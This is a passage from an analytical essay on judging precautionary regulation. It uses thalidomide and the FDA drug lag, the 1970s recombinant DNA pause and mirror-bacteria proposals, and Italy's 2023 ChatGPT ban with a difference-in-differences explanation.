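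Companies could have produced similar evidence about the Year 2000 bug. Many tested copies of their systems with the clocks set forward and recorded what failed. If they had published those records, with an estimate of how long each fault would have taken to repair in January 2000, an economist could have calculated roughly how much harm the work prevented. Fear of lawsuits discouraged them from publishing. Congress passed a law in 1998 that gave some legal protection to firms that shared what they knew, but it was meant to speed up the repairs, and few people were thinking about how to judge the repairs afterwards.

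## Drug approval: harm from approving and harm from refusing

Drug regulators decide whether to allow a new product dozens of times a year, whereas the ozone treaty and the preparations for the year 2000 each happened once. Over time, regulators approve some drugs that injure people and refuse or delay others that would have saved lives. Regulators abroad judge many of the same drugs at different times, so researchers can often compare one country with another.

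### Thalidomide in Europe and America

The West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957. Germans could buy it without a prescription, and many pregnant women took it for nausea. In September 1960 an American company applied to the FDA for permission to sell it in the United States. Under the law at the time, the company could start selling the drug unless the FDA objected within a fixed period. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who handled the application, thought its evidence of safety was weak and kept returning it as incomplete. After she read a British report of nerve damage in patients who took the drug for months, she also asked for proof that it was harmless in pregnancy.

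In November 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to babies born with missing or shortened limbs, and its maker, Grünenthal, withdrew it. The usual estimate is about 10,000 affected births worldwide, several thousand of them in West Germany. The FDA counted 17 in the United States, where the company seeking approval had given samples to doctors.

These births are much easier to count than deaths from coal smoke. These limb defects are otherwise so rare that the drug was the likely cause of nearly every case in those years. They became common after sales began and rare again about eight months after sales stopped. The drug harms the limbs only if the mother takes it during a couple of weeks early in pregnancy, so doctors could often check whether it had caused a particular case.

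The German figures can also be used to estimate roughly how many injuries Kelsey prevented. West Germany had about 4 million births in the four years when the drug was on sale. If 4,000 of those babies were affected, the rate was one in a thousand. If American sales had begun in the spring of 1961, as the company planned, and ended when Grünenthal's did, about 3 million American pregnancies would have passed through the dangerous weeks. At the German rate, 3,000 babies would have been injured. The real number might have been lower, since Americans would have needed a prescription and sales of a new drug take time to grow. It might also have been higher, because the drug could have been withdrawn later, as it was in Canada, where it stayed on sale until March 1962.

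Kelsey delayed thalidomide because the company had not shown that it was safe. She did not know that it caused birth defects, and the proof came from countries where it was already on sale. *Regulation and Drug Development* (Wardell and Lasagna, 1975) described delay as a kind of insurance against hazards that other countries discover later. Delay protects a country in this way only if other countries approve the drug first.

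### The 1962 law and the missing drugs

Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings since 1959 on high prices for drugs of doubtful value, but his bill to control the industry had too little support. *Food and drug administration's critical path initiative and innovations in drug development* describes how news reports of Kelsey's role then won the public over to stronger regulation. In October 1962, Congress passed a law that required companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe. It also removed the time limit on the FDA's decision and gave the agency control over clinical trials.

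Wardell and Lasagna point out that these requirements would not have prevented a disaster like thalidomide. The drug was an effective sedative, and the FDA had already kept it off the market under the old law. The new rules on trials might at least have restricted the distribution of samples.

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, asked what the law did to the supply of new drugs. Companies had introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical compounds a year from 1951 to 1962, and introduced only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how many they would have introduced without the law, Peltzman fitted an equation to the years 1948–62:

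new drugs in a year = a + b × prescriptions sold + c × spending on doctors − k × drugs already developed

Prescriptions and spending (both as logarithms, from about two years earlier) stand for the size of the market that companies expected. The equation explained 80% of the yearly variation in new drugs before the law. When Peltzman applied it to the years after the law, it predicted about 41 new drugs a year, and he attributed the whole shortfall of 25 to the law.

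One objection is that the fall started before the law. Companies introduced 63 new compounds in 1959 but only 27 in the year before the law took effect. Peltzman's equation treats this as an ordinary slump and predicts a recovery, but he estimated its four coefficients from 15 yearly observations. The equation also has no term for the caution that thalidomide must have caused among companies and doctors, which would have begun at the same time as the law.

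Britain is a useful comparison because it shared the thalidomide scare and any worldwide decline in discoveries. Peltzman used figures from Wardell to show that the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 and 0.52 times as many in 1966–71, a relative fall of 54%. If American introductions had kept pace with Britain's, there would have been about 35 a year, about 19 more than there were. Many drugs sold in Britain came from companies that also wanted American sales, so the American law probably reduced British introductions too and made the gap look smaller. Britain had also tightened its own checks somewhat after the scare, although *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos* notes that its legislation did not take effect until 1971. The law probably caused most of the fall, though perhaps not all.

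### Whether the missing drugs were any good

The fall in new drugs after the 1962 law did no harm if the missing drugs would have been useless. Peltzman reasoned that if companies had been fooling doctors before the law, demand for their new drugs should have dropped once doctors had tried them, but it hardly did. For one year's new drugs before the law, he estimated that exaggerated claims wasted $0.4 million in the first year, while the drugs were worth $43 million to patients beyond their price. Over their whole period of use, each year's new drugs were worth about $490 million before the law and $80 million after it. He concluded that the law's net cost was like a 5% to 10% tax on the $5 billion that Americans spent on prescriptions each year.

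This method works for a painkiller, since patients know whether the pain has gone, but it works badly for a drug meant to prevent heart attacks, because a doctor with a few dozen patients can't tell whether it has prevented any. For years doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to steady their heartbeat, and nothing in the sales figures showed a problem. In 1989 a large trial found that patients on either of two such drugs died more often than patients on a placebo. After the 1962 law, the FDA reviewed about 3,400 older products and eventually judged roughly 1,000 of them ineffective.

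Peltzman tried to answer this objection with expert opinion. The American Medical Association had evaluated 80 of the compounds introduced in 1960–62. Of these, he counted 8 as ineffective or unproven and another 8 as no better than a cheaper alternative. Among 94 compounds from 1964–70, the counts were 2 and 7. Even when he assumed that doctors always prescribed such drugs for the wrong purpose, the waste before the law came to about a third of the benefit. This supports his conclusion for new compounds, but he left out combination products, which the Association criticised heavily and which made up much of the market.

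Peltzman's 1973 paper measures what people would pay for drugs, so his figure is not a death toll. His method does not suit unusually harmful or beneficial drugs, which he covered in a longer study. The 2026 opinion article *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* credits the 1973 paper with finding no measurable improvement in safety, but Peltzman wrote that he did not examine safety in that paper.

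### The drug lag

Between 1962 and 1971, nearly four times as many new drugs became available only in Britain as only in the United States, according to *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (Wardell, 1973). Of the drugs that reached both countries at different times, about twice as many arrived in Britain first. The American delay became known as the drug lag. Propranolol, a heart drug, went on sale in Britain three years before the United States, where the FDA at first approved it only for minor uses. The agency took another five years to approve it for angina, although American doctors could legally prescribe it for angina in the meantime.

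Wardell (1974) concluded in *Therapeutic implications of the drug lag* that Britain had gained overall. New drugs poisoned more people there but caused only a tiny part of the total harm from drugs, and older alternatives would have harmed some of the same patients. Wardell and Lasagna cite a study of more than 6,000 North American hospital patients in which treatment caused 27 deaths, only two associated with new or recent drugs.

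Starting the comparison in 1962 makes Britain look better because it leaves out thalidomide. A permissive system that allows one such disaster every thirty years will look better than a strict one in most decades. Asthma deaths in Britain also rose sharply in the 1960s, and one possible cause is a high-strength inhaler that no company had applied to sell in the United States. Wardell and Lasagna set this case aside because the drug was old, which is fair when comparing new compounds but less fair when comparing how safe patients were in each country.

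Britain also watched drugs more closely once they were on sale. It employed 80 part-time physicians to follow up reports of bad reactions, and companies withdrew at least two drugs there because of toxicity. A country that copied Britain's quick approvals without this monitoring might not have had the same benefits.

Econlib reports Wardell's calculation that more than 3,700 Americans may have died because of the lag, as they used more dangerous sleeping pills during five years when Britain had a safer one, nitrazepam. This is plausible because overdoses of the older barbiturates were often fatal. But the number depends on how many patients would have switched to nitrazepam, and on how many of those who overdosed deliberately would have found another method.

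Wardell and Lasagna admitted that they could not separate the FDA's influence from that of industry and other causes. They did have one useful test, because the FDA relaxed some of its practices in the early 1970s. By 1974 the British lead in antibacterial drugs had disappeared. In *The drug lag*, an update for 1977–87, Britain had 70 drugs that the United States lacked and the United States had 54 that Britain lacked, a far smaller imbalance than in the 1960s. Drugs still reached American patients about two years later on average.

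In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to hire more reviewers. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that the faster decisions saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn as unsafe led to the loss of at most about 56,000. This is a better comparison than the one with Britain, because the law changed the speed of review more than the standard of evidence and the study measured both kinds of harm in the same unit.

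### Blame for approvals and blame for delays

When the FDA approves a harmful drug, reporters can interview the victims and Congress can ask who signed the approval. Patients who die because a useful drug was delayed are much harder to identify, so officials who want to keep their jobs tend to ask for another trial. FDA commissioner Alexander Schmidt complained in 1974 that he could not find a single congressional committee investigation into a failure to approve a drug, while the hearings criticising approvals were too numerous to count.

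Hospitals seem to behave similarly. Peltzman found that new drugs introduced in 1960–62 had 14% of sales in their categories outside hospitals after one year, but less than 6% inside them. Three years later the shares were 14% and 12%, so hospitals had come to agree with ordinary doctors. He suggested that large institutions are cautious because one wrong decision affects many patients and attracts publicity, though he thought slow committees might also explain the delay.

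The FDA moves faster for some patients than for others, which suggests that it is blamed for delays as well as for harmful approvals. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter found that it reviewed drugs more quickly when the disease received more news coverage and had wealthier patient organisations. In 1988 AIDS activists surrounded the agency's headquarters to demand earlier access to drugs, and over the next few years the FDA created faster routes for drugs that treat life-threatening diseases.

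Pressure from patients can also lead regulators to approve drugs that later trials don't support. In 2022 the FDA approved Relyvrio for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves, after patients campaigned for it. The main evidence was a trial with 137 participants, and the agency's advisers had at first voted against the drug. In 2024 a larger trial found no benefit, and the company withdrew the drug.

So how far the agency leans towards caution depends on whether the people who suffer from a delay can see it and organise. ALS patients knew which drug they were waiting for, but nobody campaigns for a compound that a company abandoned in 1965 because trials had become too expensive. Many of Peltzman's missing drugs were probably like this.

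### Choosing a standard of evidence for each disease

Whether the FDA is too strict or too lax depends on how much worse it is to approve an ineffective drug than to refuse an effective one. In a typical trial, researchers give the drug to one group and a placebo or an existing treatment to another. The drug passes if the difference between the groups is larger than chance would usually produce. By convention, a useless drug may have at most a 2.5% chance of passing, whatever the disease. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) instead chose this false-positive rate and the size of the trial together to minimize expected harm to patients.

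Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), an earlier version of the same paper, shows the steps. Half of all drugs that reach the trial are assumed to work and half to be useless but harmful. Then

expected harm = ½ × (N × c₁ × α + N × c₂ × β) + harm during the trial

N is the number of people with the disease, α is the chance that a useless drug passes, and β is the chance that a working drug fails. The harm per patient is c₁ if regulators approve a useless drug and c₂ if they reject a working one. Harm during the trial includes side effects among participants and the wait for everyone else with the disease.

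The authors measured c₂ by the severity of the disease, on a scale where 0 is full health and 1 is death:

c₂ = (deaths + years lived with disability) ÷ (deaths + people living with the disease)

Each year with the disease counts as a fraction of a year, depending on how disabling the disease is. Using American data for 2010, they obtained 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer, which is usually much milder. They set c₁ at 0.07 for every disease, based on the harm that medical treatment does in general.

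The table gives the harm per 1,000 patients after a trial with 1,027 patients in each group, the size that the 2015 paper recommends for pancreatic cancer. One unit of harm equals one death.

| Disease | False-positive rate | Harm if the drug is useless | Harm if the drug works | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 2.5% | 2 | 136 | 69 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 27.9% | 20 | 9 | 14 |
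| Prostate cancer | 2.5% | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Prostate cancer | 27.9% | 20 | 1 | 10 |

Under the strict rule, this trial would miss a working drug about 19% of the time, which would seriously harm people with pancreatic cancer. The looser rule cuts their expected harm by four-fifths but increases it for men with prostate cancer, who have less to gain from a new drug and as much to lose from a bad one.

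When trial size could also vary, the best false-positive rate in the 2015 version was 27.9% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% for prostate cancer. In that version, the best rate was above 2.5% for 20 of the 25 deadly diseases examined. The published paper gives ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

Much of the difference between the two cancers comes from the size of the trials. The recommended trial for prostate cancer has 2,414 patients in each group, so it can keep both error rates low. If regulators demanded a trial that large for pancreatic cancer, the same formula would set the false-positive rate at about 5%. The 27.9% rate for pancreatic cancer partly reflects a judgement that people with a deadly disease cannot wait for a big trial.

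Two assumptions raise the figure for pancreatic cancer. The model counts the entire burden of the disease as the harm of rejecting a working drug, as if the drug were a cure, but most new cancer drugs add only weeks or months of life. If the drug removed a tenth of the burden, the best rate for the 1,027-patient trial would be about 8%. The model also assumes that half of the drugs work. If only one in ten did, and each of those were a cure, the best rate would again be about 8%. A looser standard might itself lower that share, since companies would have more reason to test weak candidates. But Montazerhodjat and Lo calculated that the rate should rise to 51.2% if 60% of the drugs worked. The argument for a looser standard in deadly diseases holds in each of these cases, though the exact percentage depends on the assumptions.

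The FDA has moved towards using this kind of information. By March 2026 it had issued draft guidance on Bayesian methods, which combine a trial's results with what researchers knew beforehand. The guidance treats this prior knowledge as information from before the study, not as personal belief, and *Considering some anti Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) supports that choice. Good earlier evidence for a drug could then justify a smaller trial. Regulators can use prior evidence to estimate how likely a drug is to work, but they would still have to decide how much worse it is to reject a cure for pancreatic cancer than to approve a useless pill.

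### Many small decisions or one large one

Researchers can study the FDA's mistakes because the agency makes so many decisions. If an agency rules on 400 drugs in ten years and gets 5% of them wrong, it makes 20 mistakes, which may be enough to show whether a change in the rules helped. A government that decides once whether to permit a general-purpose technology, such as advanced AI, will have no such record and cannot rely on its errors averaging out.

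Drug companies can also assign patients to treatment at random. Developers can do the same for a narrow use of AI, such as a program that helps radiologists find tumours, but a trial with a thousand users would not reveal harms that appear only when almost everyone uses AI. Even drug trials miss some dangers, and Wardell and Lasagna observed that drugs had caused widespread, catastrophic harm only after going on sale. Regulators could then take the drug off the market, which is easier than withdrawing software that businesses have built into most of their work.

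Comparisons with other countries would be less reliable for AI than for thalidomide. A pill sold in Hamburg could not injure a baby in Ohio, but an AI system developed in one country can affect jobs and computer security in another. Regulators would also struggle to fill in the formula above. A drug for pancreatic cancer has a known group of patients, and doctors have already measured the disease's toll, but nobody has comparable figures for everything a general-purpose technology might cure or damage.

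## The pause on recombinant DNA research in the 1970s

In 1974, biologists suspended some of their own recombinant DNA experiments. Unlike drug regulators, they could not learn from other countries or from their own past decisions, because researchers everywhere stopped together and the experiments were new. They restarted most of the work within a year, under strict rules that the US government began to relax at the end of the decade.

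Researchers make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from different organisms and joining the pieces. They usually put the result into a bacterium, which copies the foreign genes each time it divides.

### The Berg letter and the Asilomar meeting

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join DNA from a monkey virus called SV40 to bacterial genes, and his group considered putting the hybrid into *E. coli*. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned to object, and Berg postponed the *E. coli* experiment. This account comes from *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), a history by the director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) during most of the controversy.

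Some reassuring evidence already existed. Several million people had received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40, and virologists who met in January 1973 knew of no change in the recipients' cancer rates. But cancers can take decades to appear, and nobody had yet studied the recipients thoroughly.

Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer then found a much simpler way to join and copy DNA. According to the Distillations essay *An Absolute Good?* (2025), scientists began calling Berg for materials, and he found that some had not thought about the dangers of what they planned.

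In July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore et al., 1974) asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The Berg letter, as it became known, had eleven signatories, who wrote that they were acting on a potential risk, not a demonstrated one, and that the pause might end some worthwhile experiments. They asked NIH to oversee experiments to measure the hazards, and called for an international meeting early in 1975.

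About 150 scientists came to that meeting at the Asilomar conference centre in California. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the letter but now wanted the pause to end without detailed restrictions. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months. On the last morning, 27 February 1975, the participants agreed overwhelmingly that work should resume with safeguards. Only four or five people, including Watson and Cohen, voted against the organisers' full statement.

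The complete halt lasted seven months, and everyone observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

### Rules that could change

*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) matched four levels of containment to the estimated risk of each kind of experiment.

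| Estimated risk | Main precautions added at this level | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Lab coats, no food or smoking, prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
| Low | No pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that creates spray | Most genes from cold-blooded animals |
| Moderate | Gloves, air pressure kept low so that air flows inward, weakened bacteria | DNA from animal viruses, mammals or birds |
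| High | Air locks, showers, treatment of exhaust air and waste | Some experiments that could make bacteria more dangerous |

The statement kept some experiments off limits, such as copying the genes of highly dangerous microbes or genes for toxins. It recommended strict standards at first, to be revised as researchers learned more, and said that many of the hazards might prove smaller than feared.

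NIH adopted the statement as interim rules the next day and issued full guidelines on 23 June 1976. These had four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and separate grades for bacteria bred to die outside the laboratory. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, had championed such bacteria at Asilomar. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist who had promised to stop some of his own experiments in response to the Berg letter, then built a strain of *E. coli* that depends on nutrients it is unlikely to find in the gut.

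### Testing the danger on mice

Fredrickson points out that the experiments people feared were also the ones that could show whether the fear was justified. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, two NIH virologists, avoided this problem by using polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily but is not known to harm people. Their test of whether bacteria carrying the virus's DNA could infect an animal directly addressed the second type of experiment in the Berg letter.

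The guidelines required P4 containment for the test, so the team had to wait until NIH opened a suitable laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland in 1978. They inserted the complete viral DNA into *E. coli* using either a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy) or a phage (a virus that infects bacteria). They fed this material to mice or injected it, then checked the animals' blood for antibodies against polyoma. Mice produce these antibodies even after a slight infection, so the test was very sensitive.

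For comparison, the group also measured how infectious the viral DNA was on its own. *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (Israel, Chan and colleagues, 1979) reports that injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than the whole virus at infecting mice, though a thousandth of a microgram or less was still typically enough to infect them. Mice that ate micrograms of the DNA did not become infected, so swallowing it was at least about a thousand times less effective than injecting it.

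Bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA did not infect any mice. The researchers had cut open the DNA's natural ring to insert it, and mouse cells could not close the ring again. When the team cut the viral DNA back out with an enzyme, it did infect mice, which confirmed that the test could detect an infection. The one worrying result was that injecting phage that carried two copies end to end infected some mice, because their cells could rebuild a complete ring from the two copies.

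Critics at the time correctly argued that this last result revealed a new route of infection, but the route required an injection and was far less efficient than infection with the virus itself, which researchers already handled under much lighter precautions. A more serious weakness was that the team had tested only one virus in one kind of bacterium. The experiments showed that bacteria are a poor vehicle for a virus like polyoma, but they could not rule out every hazard on the Berg letter's list.

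NIH first substantially relaxed the rules in December 1978, before the main polyoma results were published in March 1979. It relied partly on a 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, where specialists concluded that K-12, the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was very unlikely to become a dangerous gut microbe. The polyoma results strengthened the case for relaxing the rules further, and from January 1980 researchers could do most K-12 experiments at the lowest level of containment.

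Research that was not aimed at safety also produced some of the reassurance. In 1977 biologists discovered that animal genes contain interruptions, which the cell has to edit out before it can use the gene. Bacteria cannot do this editing, so most animal genes copied straight into *E. coli* would not make a working protein. This made many of the accidents people had imagined in 1975 much less likely.

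### How much time the pause cost

Some researchers had to wait longer than the seven-month halt, because Asilomar did not let everyone resume. Anyone who wanted to copy mammalian genes needed weakened bacteria, which did not yet exist in February 1975. Researchers whose work required the highest containment could wait for years. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard took its human insulin experiment to a British military laboratory because it had no suitable facility at home.

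Even a short delay can do a lot of harm if nobody makes up the lost time. Suppose that by 1995 products made with recombinant DNA were saving 12,000 lives a year. If they had all arrived seven months late, the total loss by then would be about seven months of benefits at the 1995 rate, or 7,000 lives. If researchers had made up six of the seven months, the loss would be about 1,000 lives.

Researchers probably made up much of the time lost to the pause. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, recall that useful products took longer than scientists had expected at the time of Asilomar, because manipulating genes proved unexpectedly difficult. If those difficulties were what limited progress, a few months without certain experiments would have mattered less. But Berg and Singer had led the pause, so their account may not be impartial, and nobody seems to have measured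 how much earlier any product would have appeared without it.

A second moratorium, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, is a better comparison because it affected only one city. Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for the riskier experiments, and Mayor Alfred Vellucci warned that its scientists might create a disease or a monster. In July 1976 the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to *Current Opinion* by Science for the People, an activist group that had campaigned for public control of the research. The council later extended it by three months, as The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports.

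Laboratories in other cities could continue under the NIH guidelines. Lydia Villa-Komaroff, a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard, moved to Cold Spring Harbor to keep trying to copy silk moth genes, but her experiments there failed. She returned to Harvard in 1977, after the moratorium, and began working on insulin in Gilbert's group. In 1978 the group reported that its bacteria had made a precursor of rat insulin. A team in San Francisco had already copied the rat insulin gene in 1977.

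The moratorium disrupted her work, but it explains at most part of the gap between the two insulin results. The two teams used different methods and had different goals, and Harvard's new laboratory would have taken time to build anyway. The council let the research resume in February 1977, so the moratorium delayed Cambridge scientists by at most about seven months. The delay for the rest of the world was shorter because the Cambridge scientists' rivals kept working.

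Some people in Cambridge think the city gained in the end. Cambridge Day (2026) credits the council's deliberations with the biotechnology boom in the city's Kendall Square district, and The Harvard Crimson reports that clear local rules gave investors the stability they needed. The rules evidently did not drive companies away. But a large biotechnology industry also grew up around San Francisco, and both places had leading universities, so Cambridge might have done as well without its ordinance.

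### Why the research could restart

The pause was easy to reverse because few laboratories had the necessary skills, and the field's leading researchers had asked for the pause themselves. They also depended on a few funders. NIH paid for much of the work in the United States and some in Europe, so once it adopted the Asilomar rules, most researchers knew what they had to do to resume.

Restarting was also easy. A biologist who had stopped in July could take the bacteria and enzymes out of the freezer in March, although some experiments now needed costly new facilities. The pause covered only two types of experiment, so researchers kept their jobs and stayed in practice, whereas German nuclear operators lost their plants and trained staff. Biotechnology companies with investors to satisfy did not yet exist. The companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems,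 now spend vast sums competing with one another.

### Whether the pause prevented harsher laws

Watson later called the moratorium "a silly emotional response" and said scientists should be ashamed of it. He thought it had delayed valuable research to guard against dangers nobody could measure, and had alarmed the public. He had been more cautious at the 1973 meeting. When a colleague suggested that five or ten deaths might be acceptable if the work helped control cancer, Watson objected that the victims could be people who had no part in the research.

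Berg and Singer reply that scientists gained from being open about the risks. They argue that the public debate built support for a moderate approach and helped avoid restrictive national legislation. This is an avoided-disaster claim in which the legislation is the disaster.

Legislation was a real threat. By 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills to regulate the research, according to Distillations. One would have punished violations of the NIH guidelines with fines of up to $50,000 and imprisonment. Another would have created a national commission, made up mostly of nonscientists, to license laboratories. None of the bills became law.

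But all this happened after the moratorium, and Watson could argue that the scientists had caused the alarm they later had to calm. Berg himself seems to have had doubts. In 1977 he told a senator that the whole exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous", and when a television interviewer asked whether he would do it again, he said he did not know.

The public would probably have become worried even without the pause. *Science* had published a warning from Singer and a colleague in 1973, and Harvard's building plans would still have drawn attention. Politicians would then have faced the same frightening stories with no guidelines to adopt. In Cambridge, the guidelines helped the city settle the dispute. A review board of residents, including a nun and an engineer, heard more than 100 hours of testimony and recommended letting the work go ahead. The Cambridge City Council then made the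 NIH rules binding in the city and added some requirements, such as a safety manual for each institution.

Watson and Berg may both be right, because the pause probably made Congress more likely to consider a harsh law but less likely to pass one. One case is not enough to tell which effect was larger.

### What hindsight can show

By 1995, Berg and Singer wrote, scientists had done millions of recombinant DNA experiments without a documented harm to public health. They concluded that the people who had seen no risk at all were right. Most of the experiments took place after NIH had relaxed its rules, so this record is much stronger evidence about the danger than years without harm under a strict ban, which would show very little. If each experiment had a 3 in a million chance of causing a detectable public health incident, the chance of seeing none in a million experiments would be about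 5%. The true risk of an ordinary experiment is therefore probably lower than 3 in a million.

The record is less informative about the experiments that remained restricted, such as those with highly dangerous microbes. It also cannot show how safe the work would have been without precautions in 1975, when biologists with little training in handling germs still sucked liquids into pipettes by mouth.

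Fredrickson argues that a fair judge of Asilomar should ignore both the absence of accidents and the enormous benefits that followed, because participants could not have known about either. By that standard, the seven-month pause looks reasonable, because the possible harm was serious, the evidence was thin, and the signatories had asked for a narrow halt and a meeting to review it. David Baltimore signed the letter and set aside some of his own work. "Ignorance led to fear," he told Distillations for the anniversary.

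The argument that the strict rules after the pause lasted too long is stronger than the argument that the pause should never have happened. At Asilomar, two British scientists had presented evidence that the E. coli strain K-12 was unlikely to pass its plasmids to other gut bacteria, and a working group had considered how unlikely the strain was to become dangerous. According to Fredrickson, the debate moved too quickly for participants to absorb these points. Similar reasoning did not prevail until 1977, and NIH then took more than a year to revise its rules.

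### Mirror bacteria

Scientists returned to Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary and discussed mirror life, among other subjects. Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves. All known life uses right-handed DNA and mostly left-handed amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout.

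In December 2024, in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues called for a halt to efforts to build bacteria from mirror-image molecules before anyone succeeded. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might grow unchecked inside people, animals and plants. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it. It could use fewer nutrients, but the group thought nature contains enough for it to spread. They could not rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species.

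The method that worked for recombinant DNA cannot fully settle this question. Rowe and Martin could use a mouse virus that already existed in nature, so even a leak would have changed little. Fully testing a mirror bacterium would require building one. Researchers could make it depend on a nutrient that does not occur in nature, as Curtiss did with his *E. coli*, but Adamala and colleagues warn that someone could remove that safeguard fairly easily once the organism existed.

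Scientists can still test parts of the argument. They have found that mirror proteins resist cutting by immune cells and do not reliably trigger antibodies. They can also study how immune systems respond to other mirror molecules without making a living cell, and strong responses would weaken the case for a ban. According to AAI (2025), the news service of an association of immunologists, the researcher Perrin thought the warning needed a deeper discussion of how the immune system might cope and of the many drugs that could help. The objection is reasonable for human patients, but nobody could treat all the world's wild plants and animals.

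Adamala and colleagues also want research on mirror molecules to continue, and they argue that a ban on mirror bacteria would sacrifice little because chemists can make useful mirror molecules without them. The history of recombinant DNA is a reason for some caution about this claim, because Berg and Singer admit that very few people at Asilomar foresaw how much the technology would achieve. But some scientists who now oppose mirror bacteria gave up their own plans, including Adamala and Glass, who write in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that they began developing a mirror cell around 2018.

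Stopping work on mirror bacteria now would sacrifice little because no laboratory is close to making one. Hunt (2024) reports in *Scientists warn of ‘unprecedented’ risks of research into mirror life* that building one within ten years would take an effort on the scale of the Human Genome Project. But further progress could make the work cheaper and allow more people to attempt it, according to a March 2026 finding by the United Nations' scientific advisory board, quoted in BBC Science Focus. A voluntary agreement like the one in 1974 would then be less reliable, because that one worked among a small group who mostly knew each other. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) recommend in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that American policymakers start work on laws and treaties early because these take a long time to put in place.

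## Italy's ban on ChatGPT in 2023

When Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some genetic experiments in 1976, laboratories elsewhere carried on, which made it easier to see what the halt had delayed. Italy's ban on ChatGPT, made by the American company OpenAI, allowed a similar comparison. For four weeks in the spring of 2023, Italians could not openly use the chatbot, while people in France, Austria and Spain could. Economists compared Italy with such countries to estimate how the ban affected software developers and publicly traded companies.

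### The order and the court case

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On 20 March 2023 a data breach affected users' conversations and subscribers' payment information, according to the news report *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (AGI, 2023). Ten days later the president of the Garante, Italy's data-protection authority, used emergency powers to stop OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. A chatbot cannot answer without processing what people type, so OpenAI blocked access from Italy.

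The Garante acted under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting huge amounts of personal data to train its models. It also objected, as it restated in *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), that some of ChatGPT's output was inaccurate and that the service did not check users' ages, although it was meant for people over 13. None of these objections concerned unemployment or the dangers of more powerful AI.

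The order gave OpenAI 20 days to explain what it had done to comply, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. In April the Garante offered to suspend the ban if OpenAI met a list of conditions by the end of the month, the deadline given in Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT*. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April. By then it had added an age check and given people a way to object to the use of their data for training, according to *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023).

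The investigation continued, and in November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million for training its models without an established legal basis, failing to report the March breach, and other violations. On 18 March 2026, a court in Rome annulled the fine without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). It did so because EU rules usually assign cross-border cases to the country where a company has its main European office, and Ireland's regulator had formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024.

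The ruling does not show that the ban was unjustified. OpenAI had appealed against the Garante's 2024 decision, not its emergency order of 2023, and no other European regulator was in charge when the Garante issued that order. The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), expects the Irish regulator to take up the original allegations.

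### Comparing changes instead of levels

The economists used difference-in-differences, a method that compares how much Italy changed with how much similar countries changed over the same days. Suppose researchers count how many developers out of every hundred publish code on an average working day.

| | Before the ban | During the ban | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 20 | 17 | −3 |
| France | 22 | 21 | −1 |
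| Difference between the changes | | | −2 |

Italian output fell from 20 to 17 during the ban, while French output fell by 1, perhaps because Easter was approaching. If France shows what would have happened in Italy anyway, Italian output would have fallen to 19 without the ban, so the ban accounts for a fall of 2. On the same assumption, looking only at Italy would overstate the effect as 3, and comparing the two countries only during the ban would overstate it as 4.

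With thousands of developers and several days of data, researchers estimate the same quantity from an equation:

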